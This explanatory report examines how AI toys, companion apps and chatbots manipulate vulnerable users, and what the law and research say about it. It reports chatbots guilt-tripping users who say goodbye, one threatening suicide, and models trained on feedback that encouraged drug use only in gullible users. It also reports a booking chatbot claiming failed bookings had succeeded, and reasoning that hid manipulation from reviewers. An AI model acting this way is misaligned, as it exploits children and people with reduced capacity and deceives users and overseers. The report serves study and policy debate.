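# AI products that exploit vulnerable users: toys, children, people with reduced capacity, and the law

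## What it means for an AI product to exploit a vulnerable user

Conversational AI products now include stuffed animals, companion apps and general-purpose chatbots. Some users find it harder than most adults to recognise when a product is misleading them or to resist it, such as young children, people with dementia or an intellectual disability, and people who are in a psychotic episode or newly bereaved. A product exploits these users when it takes advantage of that difficulty, for instance to keep them talking or paying. Researchers, consumer groups and lawmakers disagree about when this happens and how much of it the law should forbid.

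In one invented case, a six-year-old says goodnight to a talking teddy bear, and its speaker plays, "Please don't go yet. I get so lonely when you leave." In another, an 80-year-old woman with moderate dementia types goodnight to a companion app, and the same message appears on her screen. The child stays up another twenty minutes and the woman another two hours. It is not obvious what, if anything, is wrong in either case. Nobody forced them to stay, both may have enjoyed the time, and children have always played with toys that pretend to have feelings. But neither the bear nor the app is lonely, and a company may earn more when conversations run long.

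Real products come close to this. The New Statesman (2025) reported that when a researcher told Miko 3, a robot for children, that she had to leave, it replied that it really enjoyed being with her. Asked later how it would feel if she went, it answered "I would feel very sad if you went away". *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) studied 16 adults who had begun romantic relationships with chatbots between the ages of 18 and 25. When one woman tried to break up with her chatbot, it replied "Please don't leave me" and threatened suicide.

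### The products and who sells them

An AI toy is a physical toy that uses a language model to hold open-ended conversations. Fairplay's *AI Toys are NOT Safe for Kids* (2025), an advisory from a children's advocacy group, names Miko, Curio Interactive's Grem, Gabbo and Grok, and products from Folotoy and Roybi. Miko also sells a subscription with extra content for its robot, so it continues to earn money after the initial sale. Nearly half of American parents have bought or considered buying an AI toy, according to Common Sense Media's *AI in the Toy Box* (2026). The age on the box is a poor guide to who plays with the toy. Common Sense Media found toys labelled 13+ whose advertising featured children aged three to eight.

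An AI companion is a chatbot built to act as a friend, partner or confidant over many conversations. Replika, Character.AI, Nomi and Kindroid are well-known examples, and Snapchat offers one called My AI inside its messaging app. Their makers commonly charge for subscriptions or for messages beyond a free daily allowance. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants said that her AI boyfriend would quarrel with her and block her, and that she would use up her free messages trying to win him back and then have to pay.

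General chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are sold as assistants, but many people use them for company. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults, a third of whom had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Of those, 68% had used a general chatbot and 5% a dedicated companion app. A rule that covered only products marketed as companions would therefore miss most of this use.

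### Persuasion, deception, coercion and manipulation

Jim Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, says in Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026) that AI toys have dangerous and manipulative tendencies. Whether the goodbye plea is manipulative depends on what manipulation is, which philosophers have not settled.

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives an influential account of manipulation. Suppose a grandmother wants a child to stay up and talk. She persuades the child if she truthfully says she is lonely, or perhaps offers an incentive such as another story, because the child can weigh what she openly offers. She coerces the child if she threatens to throw away the child's toys, because this leaves only one acceptable option. She deceives the child if she falsely says that the child's mother has agreed to a later bedtime, because this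 causes a false belief. She manipulates the child if she mentions, as though in passing, the vase the child broke last week, knowing that guilt will weaken the child's resolve.

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulated person does not fully understand why she acted as she did, whereas a coerced person understands the situation and decides to give in. Manipulators often deceive, but they can also use a well-timed true statement. Exploiting a weakness and targeting a particular person make hidden influence more effective, but neither is necessary for manipulation.

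On this account, the goodbye plea is a nuisance rather than manipulation when its target is a healthy adult who knows that the companion is software and that its maker profits from long conversations. Susser and colleagues deny that an open guilt trip is manipulation, because someone who knows that another person is guilting her can take that into account, and if she gives in, she has acted on a bad reason. They reach the same conclusion about a similar case, the notifications Uber sent to urge drivers to keep working as they tried to log off. The pressure was real, but the drivers could see it. The conclusion would change if Uber had secretly timed the messages to the drivers' unpaid bills.

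The child and the woman are in a different position. The definition also covers influence that keeps people from noticing it by "undermining usually reliable assumptions", and people can usually rely on the assumption that anyone who pleads loneliness has feelings. The bear can use the same words as the grandmother, but only her reason is true. The user can see the request to stay but may not see that nobody is lonely and that a company gains from the delay.

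It is uncertain how far a given six-year-old is deceived by an AI toy. Spichak (2026) reports that the researcher Emily Goodacre worries children may not understand that a toy has no real emotions. Common Sense Media allows that children from six to twelve may know what AI is, but still objects to toys that foster emotional dependence. Because it is hard to prove what went on in one person's head, Susser and colleagues judge a practice by whether a reasonable person would expect it to result in manipulation. A reasonable person would fairly clearly expect that of a pleading bear sold to small children.

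The hidden-influence account is a poor fit for adults who know they are talking to an AI and keep using it. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants suspected that her AI companion's unprompted messages were partly the platform's attempt to get her chatting, but she still felt that he might need her company. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets (2026)* explains this by arguing that these products engage the system that moves people to look after others, as well as the one that makes them seek comfort. A companion that expresses a need prompts users to care for it, and they may keep responding this way even when they know the need is simulated.

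Other accounts fit such cases better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised March 2026) lists guilt trips and emotional blackmail among ordinary examples of manipulation and describes two theories that would include them. If manipulation is trickery, it can work by inducing an emotion that does not suit the situation, such as guilt about abandoning a machine. If it is pressure short of coercion, the plea qualifies because it makes leaving feel unpleasant. A workable definition that covers both is influence that bypasses a person's judgement or exploits weaknesses in it instead of giving reasons. This includes the bear and the app, and probably also the companion that pleads with a healthy adult.

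Susser and colleagues also hold that a manipulator must intend the influence to be hidden, but perhaps no one at the toy company wrote the bear's sentence or wanted it. The philosopher Michael Klenk, in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation can be overt and that what defines it is carelessness about whether the method shows the other person any reason to act. On that view, a company that picks whatever replies keep people talking, without checking how they do it, can manipulate its users without planning to. This seems the more useful standard for software, because an automated process may produce the plea before any employee thinks of it.

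Not everyone accepts that such influence is seriously wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Sarah Buss argues that manipulation is common in human life, including in courtship, that it often does no harm, and that its target still makes a choice. Her argument is a good reason not to treat every warm remark from a chatbot as an injury. But it is weaker when the target cannot easily find out what is going on, and it leaves open whether the extra time does the user any good.

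### Why time spent can come apart from benefit

Engagement-optimised design means building or training a product to increase how long or how often people use it. A reasonable argument for it is that people tend to spend time on what they like, so longer sessions suggest a better product. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show how this inference can fail even for a company that only wants its users to be happy. They compare the company to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

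Their model, which they built for streams of posts and videos, splits the user into an impulsive self and a forward-looking self, and takes the judgement of the forward-looking self as the measure of benefit. After each item there is a probability *p* that impulse carries the user straight on to the next. Otherwise the forward-looking self decides. That self still wants more with probability *q* after each item; once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. Each item has an average value *v* while the user still wants it, and costs *W*, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing. If the impulses are independent of the rest, the user consumes on average 1/(1 − *q*) wanted items and then *p*/(1 − *p*) unwanted ones, which gives

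net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *W* × *p*/(1 − *p*).

With *q* = 0.9, *W* = 1 and *v* = 1.5, the average session without impulse lasts ten items and yields a benefit of 5. If *p* rises to 0.8, the session grows to 14 items and the benefit falls to 1. At 0.9, a session would run to 19 items and leave the user 4 worse off than if she had never started, so a user with foresight stops opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why heavy users sometimes quit "cold turkey". But sessions also get longer when *q* rises, and then the user gains, so a company that measures only session length cannot tell whether longer sessions help or harm the user.

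A plea at bedtime seems to raise *p*, because it makes the next exchange harder to refuse but no more valuable. In the model, the forward-looking self protects the user by foreseeing a bad bargain and staying away. This may be why the user's age or illness matters. A six-year-old has little of that foresight, and moderate dementia may take much of it away, so the same design could keep harming these users long after an adult with more foresight had deleted the app.

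Competition does not necessarily correct the problem. *Clickbait vs. Quality (2024)*, a theoretical study of content platforms, shows that ranking by engagement can leave users worse off than random recommendations, although either method can be better for a mixed group of users.

Kirk and colleagues altered the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to produce five versions that ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. In their trial, 2,028 adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Sadness at the end of conversations was about 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions, and it grew over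 the month, mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychosocial health. The results show attachment growing while enjoyment faded, but the participants were a cross-section of British adults, so the results can't be assumed to apply to children or people with dementia.

### Two views of vulnerability

Many laws treat vulnerability as a fixed trait of groups that lawmakers can list in advance, such as children, because of their age, and people with dementia, because of a disability. Another approach treats it as a state that anyone can enter through grief, loneliness, a breakup or a mental health crisis. Susser and colleagues say that some vulnerabilities come from belonging to a group and others from a person's own history and circumstances, and that the two can compound each other. They cite a leaked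 2017 Facebook document about detecting when teenagers felt "worthless" or "insecure". Such detection would have combined an age group with a passing mood. Facebook called the press report about the document misleading.

A law on the trait view names the protected groups and sets stricter rules for products that reach them. It might hold a toy maker to a higher standard than the maker of an office assistant, or keep AI companions away from minors, which requires age assurance (any method of estimating or verifying a user's age). Companies can tell beforehand what such a law requires, but the list can leave out people who need protection. Suppose the woman with dementia has a daughter of 50 who has just lost her husband and uses the same app late at night. The daughter may find the plea just as hard to resist, yet she belongs to no listed group. Chen and Hiniker's participants did not belong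 to one either, although a sample of 16 volunteers, some of whom had already posted about their experiences, cannot show how common such treatment is. The list can also include people who don't need protection from a chatbot, such as many 80-year-olds.

On the state view, a law could ban the tactic for all users, so that no companion may plead with anyone who says goodbye, or it could require companies to notice distress and respond to it. To notice distress, a company must monitor its users' moods, which gives it the information a manipulator would want. A general ban avoids this monitoring but overrides the choices of adults who like a clingy companion and know what they are buying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a related worry, that talk of manipulation can become an excuse for disregarding people's choices, especially those of people outside the elite. A ban on one narrow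 tactic, with extra duties for products that children or people with reduced capacity are likely to use, seems to me to avoid the worst of both problems.

### The laws that may apply

The EU's AI Act bans certain AI systems that manipulate people or exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social and economic situation (Future of Privacy Forum, *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*). The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the core of EU consumer law, forbids traders from unfairly distorting consumers' decisions. It gives extra protection to vulnerable consumers, who belong to groups that are foreseeably easier to influence. The Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. The General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to handle personal data fairly, including what users confide to a chatbot.

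In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Product liability law lets injured people sue over a defective design. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act governs the data that online services collect from children. Some states also require companion chatbots to have certain features. A bipartisan group of senators has introduced the GUARD Act, which would bar companies from providing AI companions to minors, according to Brookings' *What happens when the toy talks back*.

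## How training for engagement can produce manipulation

If a company generates many possible replies, records which ones keep people talking and adjusts the chatbot to produce more of them, the chatbot can end up making the bear's bedtime plea without anyone having written it. Makers of social chatbots have published accounts of how they do this, and researchers who used similar training on simulated users got far more harmful results. It is harder to show that such training explains the pleas in real products, because a chatbot can also learn these lines from novels and web pages, or produce them because it was instructed to play a clingy character.

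### From a pretrained model to an engaging one

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across a large collection of writing. It can then continue almost any text, including a tearful goodbye, but it does not reliably behave like an assistant or a friend. Developers next fine-tune it on example conversations to give it a manner and a role. They usually also write a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before each conversation, which can specify a character's name and personality.

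Engagement comes in with the product's logs. The company records each reply together with what the user did next, such as writing back, leaving, asking for a different reply or tapping a thumbs-up. Engineers use one of these actions as a label and train a reward model, a second model that scores candidate replies. If the label is whether the user wrote back, the score for a reply *y* in a conversation *x* is an estimate of

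*R*(*x*, *y*) = P(the user continues, given *x* and *y*).

The company can use this score without changing the chatbot at all. In best-of-N selection, the chatbot generates *N* candidate replies at each turn and the user sees only the one with the highest score:

*y*\* = argmax *R*(*x*, *y*ᵢ), for *i* = 1, …, *N*.

Reinforcement learning instead changes the chatbot's own parameters, so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the tuned model close to the original. In the ideal case, the tuned model gives each reply a probability proportional to

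*π*(*y* | *x*) × exp(*β* × *R*(*x*, *y*)),

where *π* is the original model's probability and *β* sets how hard the training pushes.

Suppose the untuned bear would answer "goodnight" with a plea 5% of the time, and the reward model scores every plea above every ordinary farewell. If the bear gives the highest-scoring of four candidate replies, the child hears a plea whenever at least one of the four is a plea, which is 1 − 0.95⁴ or 19% of the time. With sixteen candidates, the rate is 56%. Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. If pleas score one point higher than other replies and *β* is 3, the rate rises from 5% to 51%.

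Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a general version of this result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Best-of-N selection changes the frequency of any behaviour by *N* times the covariance between the behaviour and *U* to the power *N* − 1 across the original model's replies, where *U* is the share of those replies that score no higher than a given reply. Selection therefore makes a behaviour the model already shows more common if it is over-represented among the top-scoring replies, and less common if it is under-represented there.

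The researchers tested this on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. They used many factual questions in which the user leaned towards a wrong answer. For each, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, then scored the replies with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Best-of-N selection then made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest. The method can therefore make a chatbot more or less honest, depending on which replies score higher.

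### Chai's experiment on live users

Chai Research published an early large test of engagement rewards in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). The company runs an app of chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. The researchers started with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on novels and other literature because ordinary dialogue data had made it bland. They built their reward models mainly from GPT-2, an older and smaller model, using 50 million partial conversations from the app.

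They tried several labels. One counted a reply as engaging if the user sent at least a set number of further messages, and another if the user did not press the button that asks for a different reply. The chatbot then generated four candidates at each turn and showed the one the reward model scored highest. The team compared each system with the same chatbot without a reward model, usually over twelve hours, and tested the most promising ones for thirty days on groups of at least 10,000 new users. The thirty-day gains were as follows.

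| What the reward model predicted | Change in average conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The abstract reports a larger gain in conversation length, up to 70%, but the thirty-day test is more informative because it measured both length and retention. The label that lengthened conversations the most raised retention the least. This is consistent with some of the extra conversation coming from impulse rather than value, as in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, but the experiment cannot show that this was the reason.

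Each tenfold increase in the reward model's training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length. Raising the number of candidates from four to sixteen lengthened conversations by a further 14%, but the team stayed with four because of the cost and the delay.

Irvine and colleagues assumed that people who find a chatbot's replies captivating will talk for longer and return more often. Their experiment showed that a small reward model can change how long thousands of real people talk to a chatbot, but not how the replies it chose had that effect. The researchers did not measure whether users felt better or lonelier, or whether the chosen replies included guilt trips.

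### Simulated users and the vulnerable 2%

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what such training can teach a model when some users reward harmful replies. Experimenting on real people would have been costly and ethically doubtful, so the researchers had other language models play the users and give thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to be safe. After each round of conversations, the researchers updated it to make well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

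The researchers built four settings. In one, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation such as drug use, and rated it well if it supported them. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error the user could not see. The other two involved advice about trying something harmful for the first time and questions about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The therapy chatbot encouraged drug use and violence, and the booking chatbot claimed that failed bookings had gone through.

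Not every therapy user would reward such advice, so the researchers next made only a small share of them "gameable". These users' descriptions implied that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, while the other users seemed independent and rated sound advice more highly. Even when only 2% were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to treat the other 98% properly. This maximises ratings because each group gets the kind of response it prefers. The effect persisted when the descriptions did not say outright that the gameable users were gullible.

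The researchers tried two remedies, with limited success. They mixed standard safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the data, but this reduced the harmful behaviour only a little. They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, veto harmful conversations before they entered the training data, which often helped, but no version of this filter worked well in every setting. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings but began talking users out of the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

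Scores on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often barely changed after the harmful training, and they did not differ from the original model's when 2% of users were gameable. Adding safety data improved the scores but left most of the harm in place. When the model could reason privately before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful reply as good for the user, so reading a model's reasoning may not expose the manipulation.

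The researchers decided what the simulated users would reward, which is the study's obvious weakness. The conversations were also only one or two exchanges long, and the ratings represented approval rather than time spent. Williams and colleagues respond that their result needs only a small minority of real users to reward harmful replies, which seems plausible. A model would also need some cue to distinguish these users from others. An 80-year-old with moderate dementia may well provide one by asking the same question several times, but the simulations did not include such a user.

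Results from later work with simulated audiences are less uniform. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, then measured how often the models' sales pitches misrepresented the product. With customers built from biographies, one training method raised misrepresentation by 57% in Qwen3-8B but by only 6% in Llama-3.1-8B, and the 6% increase is well within the variation between runs. Competing for approval can make a model less honest, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the model and the audience.

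### Why average scores hide the problem

Suppose vulnerable users account for 2% of conversations and a chatbot manipulates only them. If a safety reviewer reads 100 conversations drawn at random, the chance that none involves a vulnerable user is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. The chance that at most one does is 40%, and a reviewer could easily dismiss a single strange conversation. The reviewer would have to read 149 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one with a vulnerable user.

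Rarer harms are harder to catch. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the chatbot might weaken a user's judgement, for instance by validating his belief that others were persecuting him. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases. Even at one in a thousand, a random sample of 100 conversations would include none 90% of the time, and a reviewer would have to read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

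Reading more conversations does not help if the company then averages the results. Suppose reviewers rate an old version of the chatbot 9 out of 10 for all users. They rate a new version 9.2 for 98% of users and 2 for the 2% who are vulnerable. The new version's average is 9.06, so it looks like a small improvement.

Engagement figures can be misleading because successful manipulation raises them. If the vulnerable users' sessions double from 30 minutes to 60 and everyone else's stay the same, the average session grows by 2%, and the company may count this as a success. Approval ratings have the same problem. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them.

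A company can reduce the problem by reporting results separately for users who show signs of reduced capacity, or by testing each version before release on scripted conversations that simulate such users. Scripted tests don't require monitoring real users' moods, but they catch only the vulnerabilities the testers thought to include.

### Later tests on real products

Two papers from Meta describe engagement training on its live products and suggest that the choice of signal matters a great deal. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can put a heart on a reply, and they do so for about one reply in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these hearts and combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version with the heaviest weight on hearts received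 28% more of them than the baseline, but its helpfulness score dropped by 16%. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

It also began to say goodbye too often. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the chatbot asked about half as many follow-up questions. Users tend to leave hearts on warm farewells, so the training favoured farewells, even in reply to a greeting. This is the reverse of the bear's behaviour, but it came from the same general method with a different label. A reward for continued conversation would presumably discourage farewells.

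*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen successive versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was to increase engagement. Annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, and a reward model trained on these rankings guided the reinforcement learning. Of the eight versions released after the public launch in July 2024, seven beat the version they replaced in week-long tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much active users used them.

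The Meta team also trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. They used these predictions to help choose examples for fine-tuning, but decided against using them directly in reinforcement learning, partly because people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common.

By the reward model's scores, the twelfth version beat its predecessor in 71% of comparisons on user conversations, but in the live test the depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. The team then set a ceiling of 65% on such wins. The ceiling protects against a chatbot that raises its reward-model score while boring its users, but not against one that holds users by making them feel guilty, because that would raise real engagement too. Meta also ran safety filters and adversarial testing, but the reply characteristics that Nie and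 colleagues list, such as preachiness, needless refusals and overuse of emojis, do not include emotional dependence.

A company can also optimise for engagement without retraining a model. *SAGE* (2026) describes how Slingshot AI improves the system prompt of Ash, its mental health chatbot. In each cycle, the company compares the current prompt with up to three clinician-reviewed alternatives and discards any that do worse on tests for safety or sycophancy. It then judges the rest mainly by how many users return the next day. The developers defend this measure by saying that clinical questionnaires are hard to collect at scale and that heavier users' depression scores improve more. That correlation is weak support, since people who are improving may be the ones who keep using the app. The sycophancy test is still a safeguard, and neither Chai nor Meta describes a comparable one.

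### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

On 2 May, OpenAI published a fuller post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trains its models on a mix of reward signals for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the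 user ratings probably amplified the shift.

OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the release checks tested specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI decided to trust the users' response and later called this "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April it could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

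This is good evidence that a company can release a sycophantic model while its average metrics look fine. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once and has not published a test of the ratings signal alone. Thumbs-up ratings measure approval rather than time spent, so the episode does not show that OpenAI was training ChatGPT to prolong conversations.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block a release over behaviour problems even when user tests look good. Three months later, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) said that the company did not measure success by time spent or clicks and cared more about whether people had done what they came for. The company had changed how it used feedback and would remind users to take breaks during long sessions. It also said it tracks whether users return daily,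 weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign of usefulness.

Meta's stated aim for its social characters, by contrast, is to increase engagement. But the two companies' measures overlap more than their language suggests. A company that measures return visits would not count the twenty extra minutes the bear gains at bedtime, but it would count an emotionally dependent user as a success every day.

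### Imitation and personas as rival causes

Engagement training may have little to do with the bear's plea. Characters in fiction often beg someone not to leave, and a model trained on fiction may do the same when a developer asks it to play a lonely teddy bear. Chai's chatbot was trained on novels before any reward model scored its replies. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) describes companion apps that answer goodbyes with emotional appeals, but a finished app's behaviour does not show which stage of development produced it.

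The best evidence for this objection concerns sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) studied three families of open models whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. They used three benchmarks to compare the versions from before and after preference training, which teaches a model to favour the replies that raters prefer. In all nine comparisons, the earlier version had at least 92% of the later one's sycophancy score. Preference training raised the score in only four, by 4.2 percentage points on average. They conclude that developers' choice of earlier training data is more to blame.

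Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, suggest that studies disagree partly because sycophancy covers more than one behaviour. They compared 13 versions of open models. Every pretrained model already gave weight to a claim in the question, and gave it more weight if it came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But when a user simply objected, pretrained models largely kept their answers, while all the versions with later training changed their answers more often. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which a model began to follow suggested answers within the first few billion words or word fragments of pretraining.

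Yao and colleagues also show why counting changed answers can mislead. A model changes its answer to the one the user suggests only if

push ≥ gap,

where the gap is how far the model's own answer leads the suggested one, in log-odds, and the push is how much of that lead the suggestion removes. A push of 2 overturns a lead of 1 but not a lead of 3. Two models can therefore be equally open to influence and still change their answers at very different rates.

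These findings are evidence against the idea that preference training creates sycophancy. They are weaker evidence about the bear, because the open models learned from prepared pairs of better and worse replies, not from records of which replies kept the users of a live app talking, and the benchmarks measured agreement rather than pleading. The findings also fit well with the result that selection amplifies what a model already does. For example, a model may learn by imitation to plead in 5% of its replies, and a reward for continued conversation may then raise that share to half.

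An experiment could test whether a chatbot pleads with users to stay because of its persona or because of a reward for continued conversation. A developer could run one fine-tuned model with a needy persona and a neutral one, each with and without best-of-N selection for replies that prolong the conversation, and send all four versions the same goodbyes. If only the needy persona pleads, and selection makes no difference, the persona is the cause. If the neutral version also pleads more as the number of candidate replies grows, the reward is contributing. Repeating the test with confused and with independent users would show whether the pleas are concentrated on people who find them hard to resist. Training on logged feedback could produce such targeting without any instruction to do so, whereas a fixed persona would probably plead with everyone.

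The remedy depends on whether the persona or the reward causes the manipulation. If it is the persona, the company can quickly rewrite it. If it is the reward, banning certain phrases may only lead to subtler ones, as happened when the filtered booking chatbot switched from lying to discouragement. Outsiders can vary the messages they send to a product, and sometimes the persona, but they seldom have access to its reward model or earlier versions. Chai is a partial exception because it released its models and anonymised conversations in 2023, so researchers could at least check whether its reward models score "Please don't go yet" above a plain goodnight.

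## Tactics that keep people talking and their measured effects

Companion apps often respond to a user's goodbye with a plea to stay. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues counted these pleas and found that they keep adults talking, though on average for less than a minute and a half. Other researchers have run trials lasting weeks to find out whether chatbots make people lonelier or more dependent. Those trials made different comparisons, which explains why their results appear contradictory.

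### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues tested six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish, which has a mental health and wellness focus. A language model played the user and, after four exchanges, sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies to these farewells from each app, and two people independently judged which ones were manipulative. The replies came from real products in ordinary use, but the language model wrote the farewells, which the abstract describes as 1,200 "real farewells".

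Leaving out Flourish, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish gave no manipulative replies at all, so a companion can evidently do without them. Including it would lower the average to 31%. (The paper's closing discussion still puts the figure at "nearly half", which does not match its own counts.)

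The differences between apps may partly reflect which characters the researchers chose. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, they picked popular characters displayed on the screen, and a few needy ones could raise an app's rate. Chai had the lowest rate of the five, although its developers had published the experiment with rewards for continued conversation. This counts somewhat against the idea that such rewards always lead to pleading, but the audit can't establish how any of these companies trained the models they were running in 2025.

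Apps can use these replies only when users say goodbye before leaving. In a separate check of three apps, nearly a quarter of real users did. Users were more likely to say goodbye after longer conversations, so the people who already talk the most are probably the most exposed to these replies.

The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics. The most common was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. About a fifth of the manipulative replies used what they call emotional neglect, in which the chatbot implies that the user's leaving hurts it. The bear's "Please don't go yet. I get so lonely when you leave" would belong to this category.

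### How well the tactics work on adults

To measure the effect, the researchers recruited adults online and analysed results from 1,161 of them. Each participant chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion built on GPT-4, and then said goodbye. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to receive either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies modelled on the audit. Participants could then leave by pressing a prominent button or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

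| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average messages sent afterwards | Average seconds stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 0.23 | 16 |
| Hook: there is one more thing to say | 15.5% | 3.60 | 98 |
| Restraint: grabs the user's arm and refuses | 13.4% | 1.59 | 63 |
| Pressure: complains of not getting an answer | 19.8% | 1.46 | 55 |
| Premature exit: "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 0.98 | 43 |
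| Emotional neglect: "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21.1% | 0.93 | 42 |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used two tactics. The sixth tactic, carrying on as if the user had not said goodbye, made up 3.2% and was not part of the experiment.

Every tactic kept people talking more than the neutral goodbye did. The paper's headline figure, an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, refers to the number of messages people sent after the hook. It is so large because people who received a neutral goodbye hardly ever wrote back. The hook added 82 seconds to the conversation, while the needy plea, the tactic most like the bear's, added 26. That made the plea the least effective of the five, at least among adults who had started using the chatbot a quarter of an hour earlier.

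Participants also rated how angry, curious, guilty or entertained they had felt when the reply arrived. A mediation analysis then estimated how much of each tactic's effect was due to these feelings. Curiosity helped explain why the hook worked. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words after all five tactics, but not the extra time, which fits with people sending a quick retort and leaving. One participant asked, "Are you threatening me?" Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects.

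The result for enjoyment matters most. Without it, a company could argue that people stay longer because they are having a good time. Mediation analysis is fairly weak evidence for this result, since the researchers randomised the replies and not the feelings, but a second experiment with 1,160 American adults supports it more directly. After a 15-minute conversation, people who received the hook were 15 points more curious on a 100-point scale than those who received a neutral goodbye, while enjoyment was almost the same in both groups. The hook also worked just as well after five minutes as after fifteen.

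The guilt result offers limited reassurance. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations in which the participant had written back after a manipulative reply. Three-quarters of the participants repeated that they were leaving, and 43% answered politely. After the needy plea, 54% were polite, and some participants comforted the chatbot as they tried to go. The researchers had doubted that a single short conversation would create enough closeness for guilt. A child who has slept beside a toy bear for a year, or a woman who talks to the same app every night, has had much more time to become attached.

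The last experiment tested whether these tactics might drive customers away. The researchers showed 1,137 adults a short exchange from a fictional app and asked whether they would consider giving it up. The needy plea raised the average answer from 46 to 70 on a 100-point scale, but the hook left it about the same, at 43. If real customers behave this way, companies have a commercial reason to drop the needy plea and keep the hook, which is also more effective. De Freitas's summary for HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026) adds that people who perceive an intention to manipulate them are less likely to keep talking out of curiosity, but this protects only users who can recognise the tactic.

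### Tactics before the goodbye

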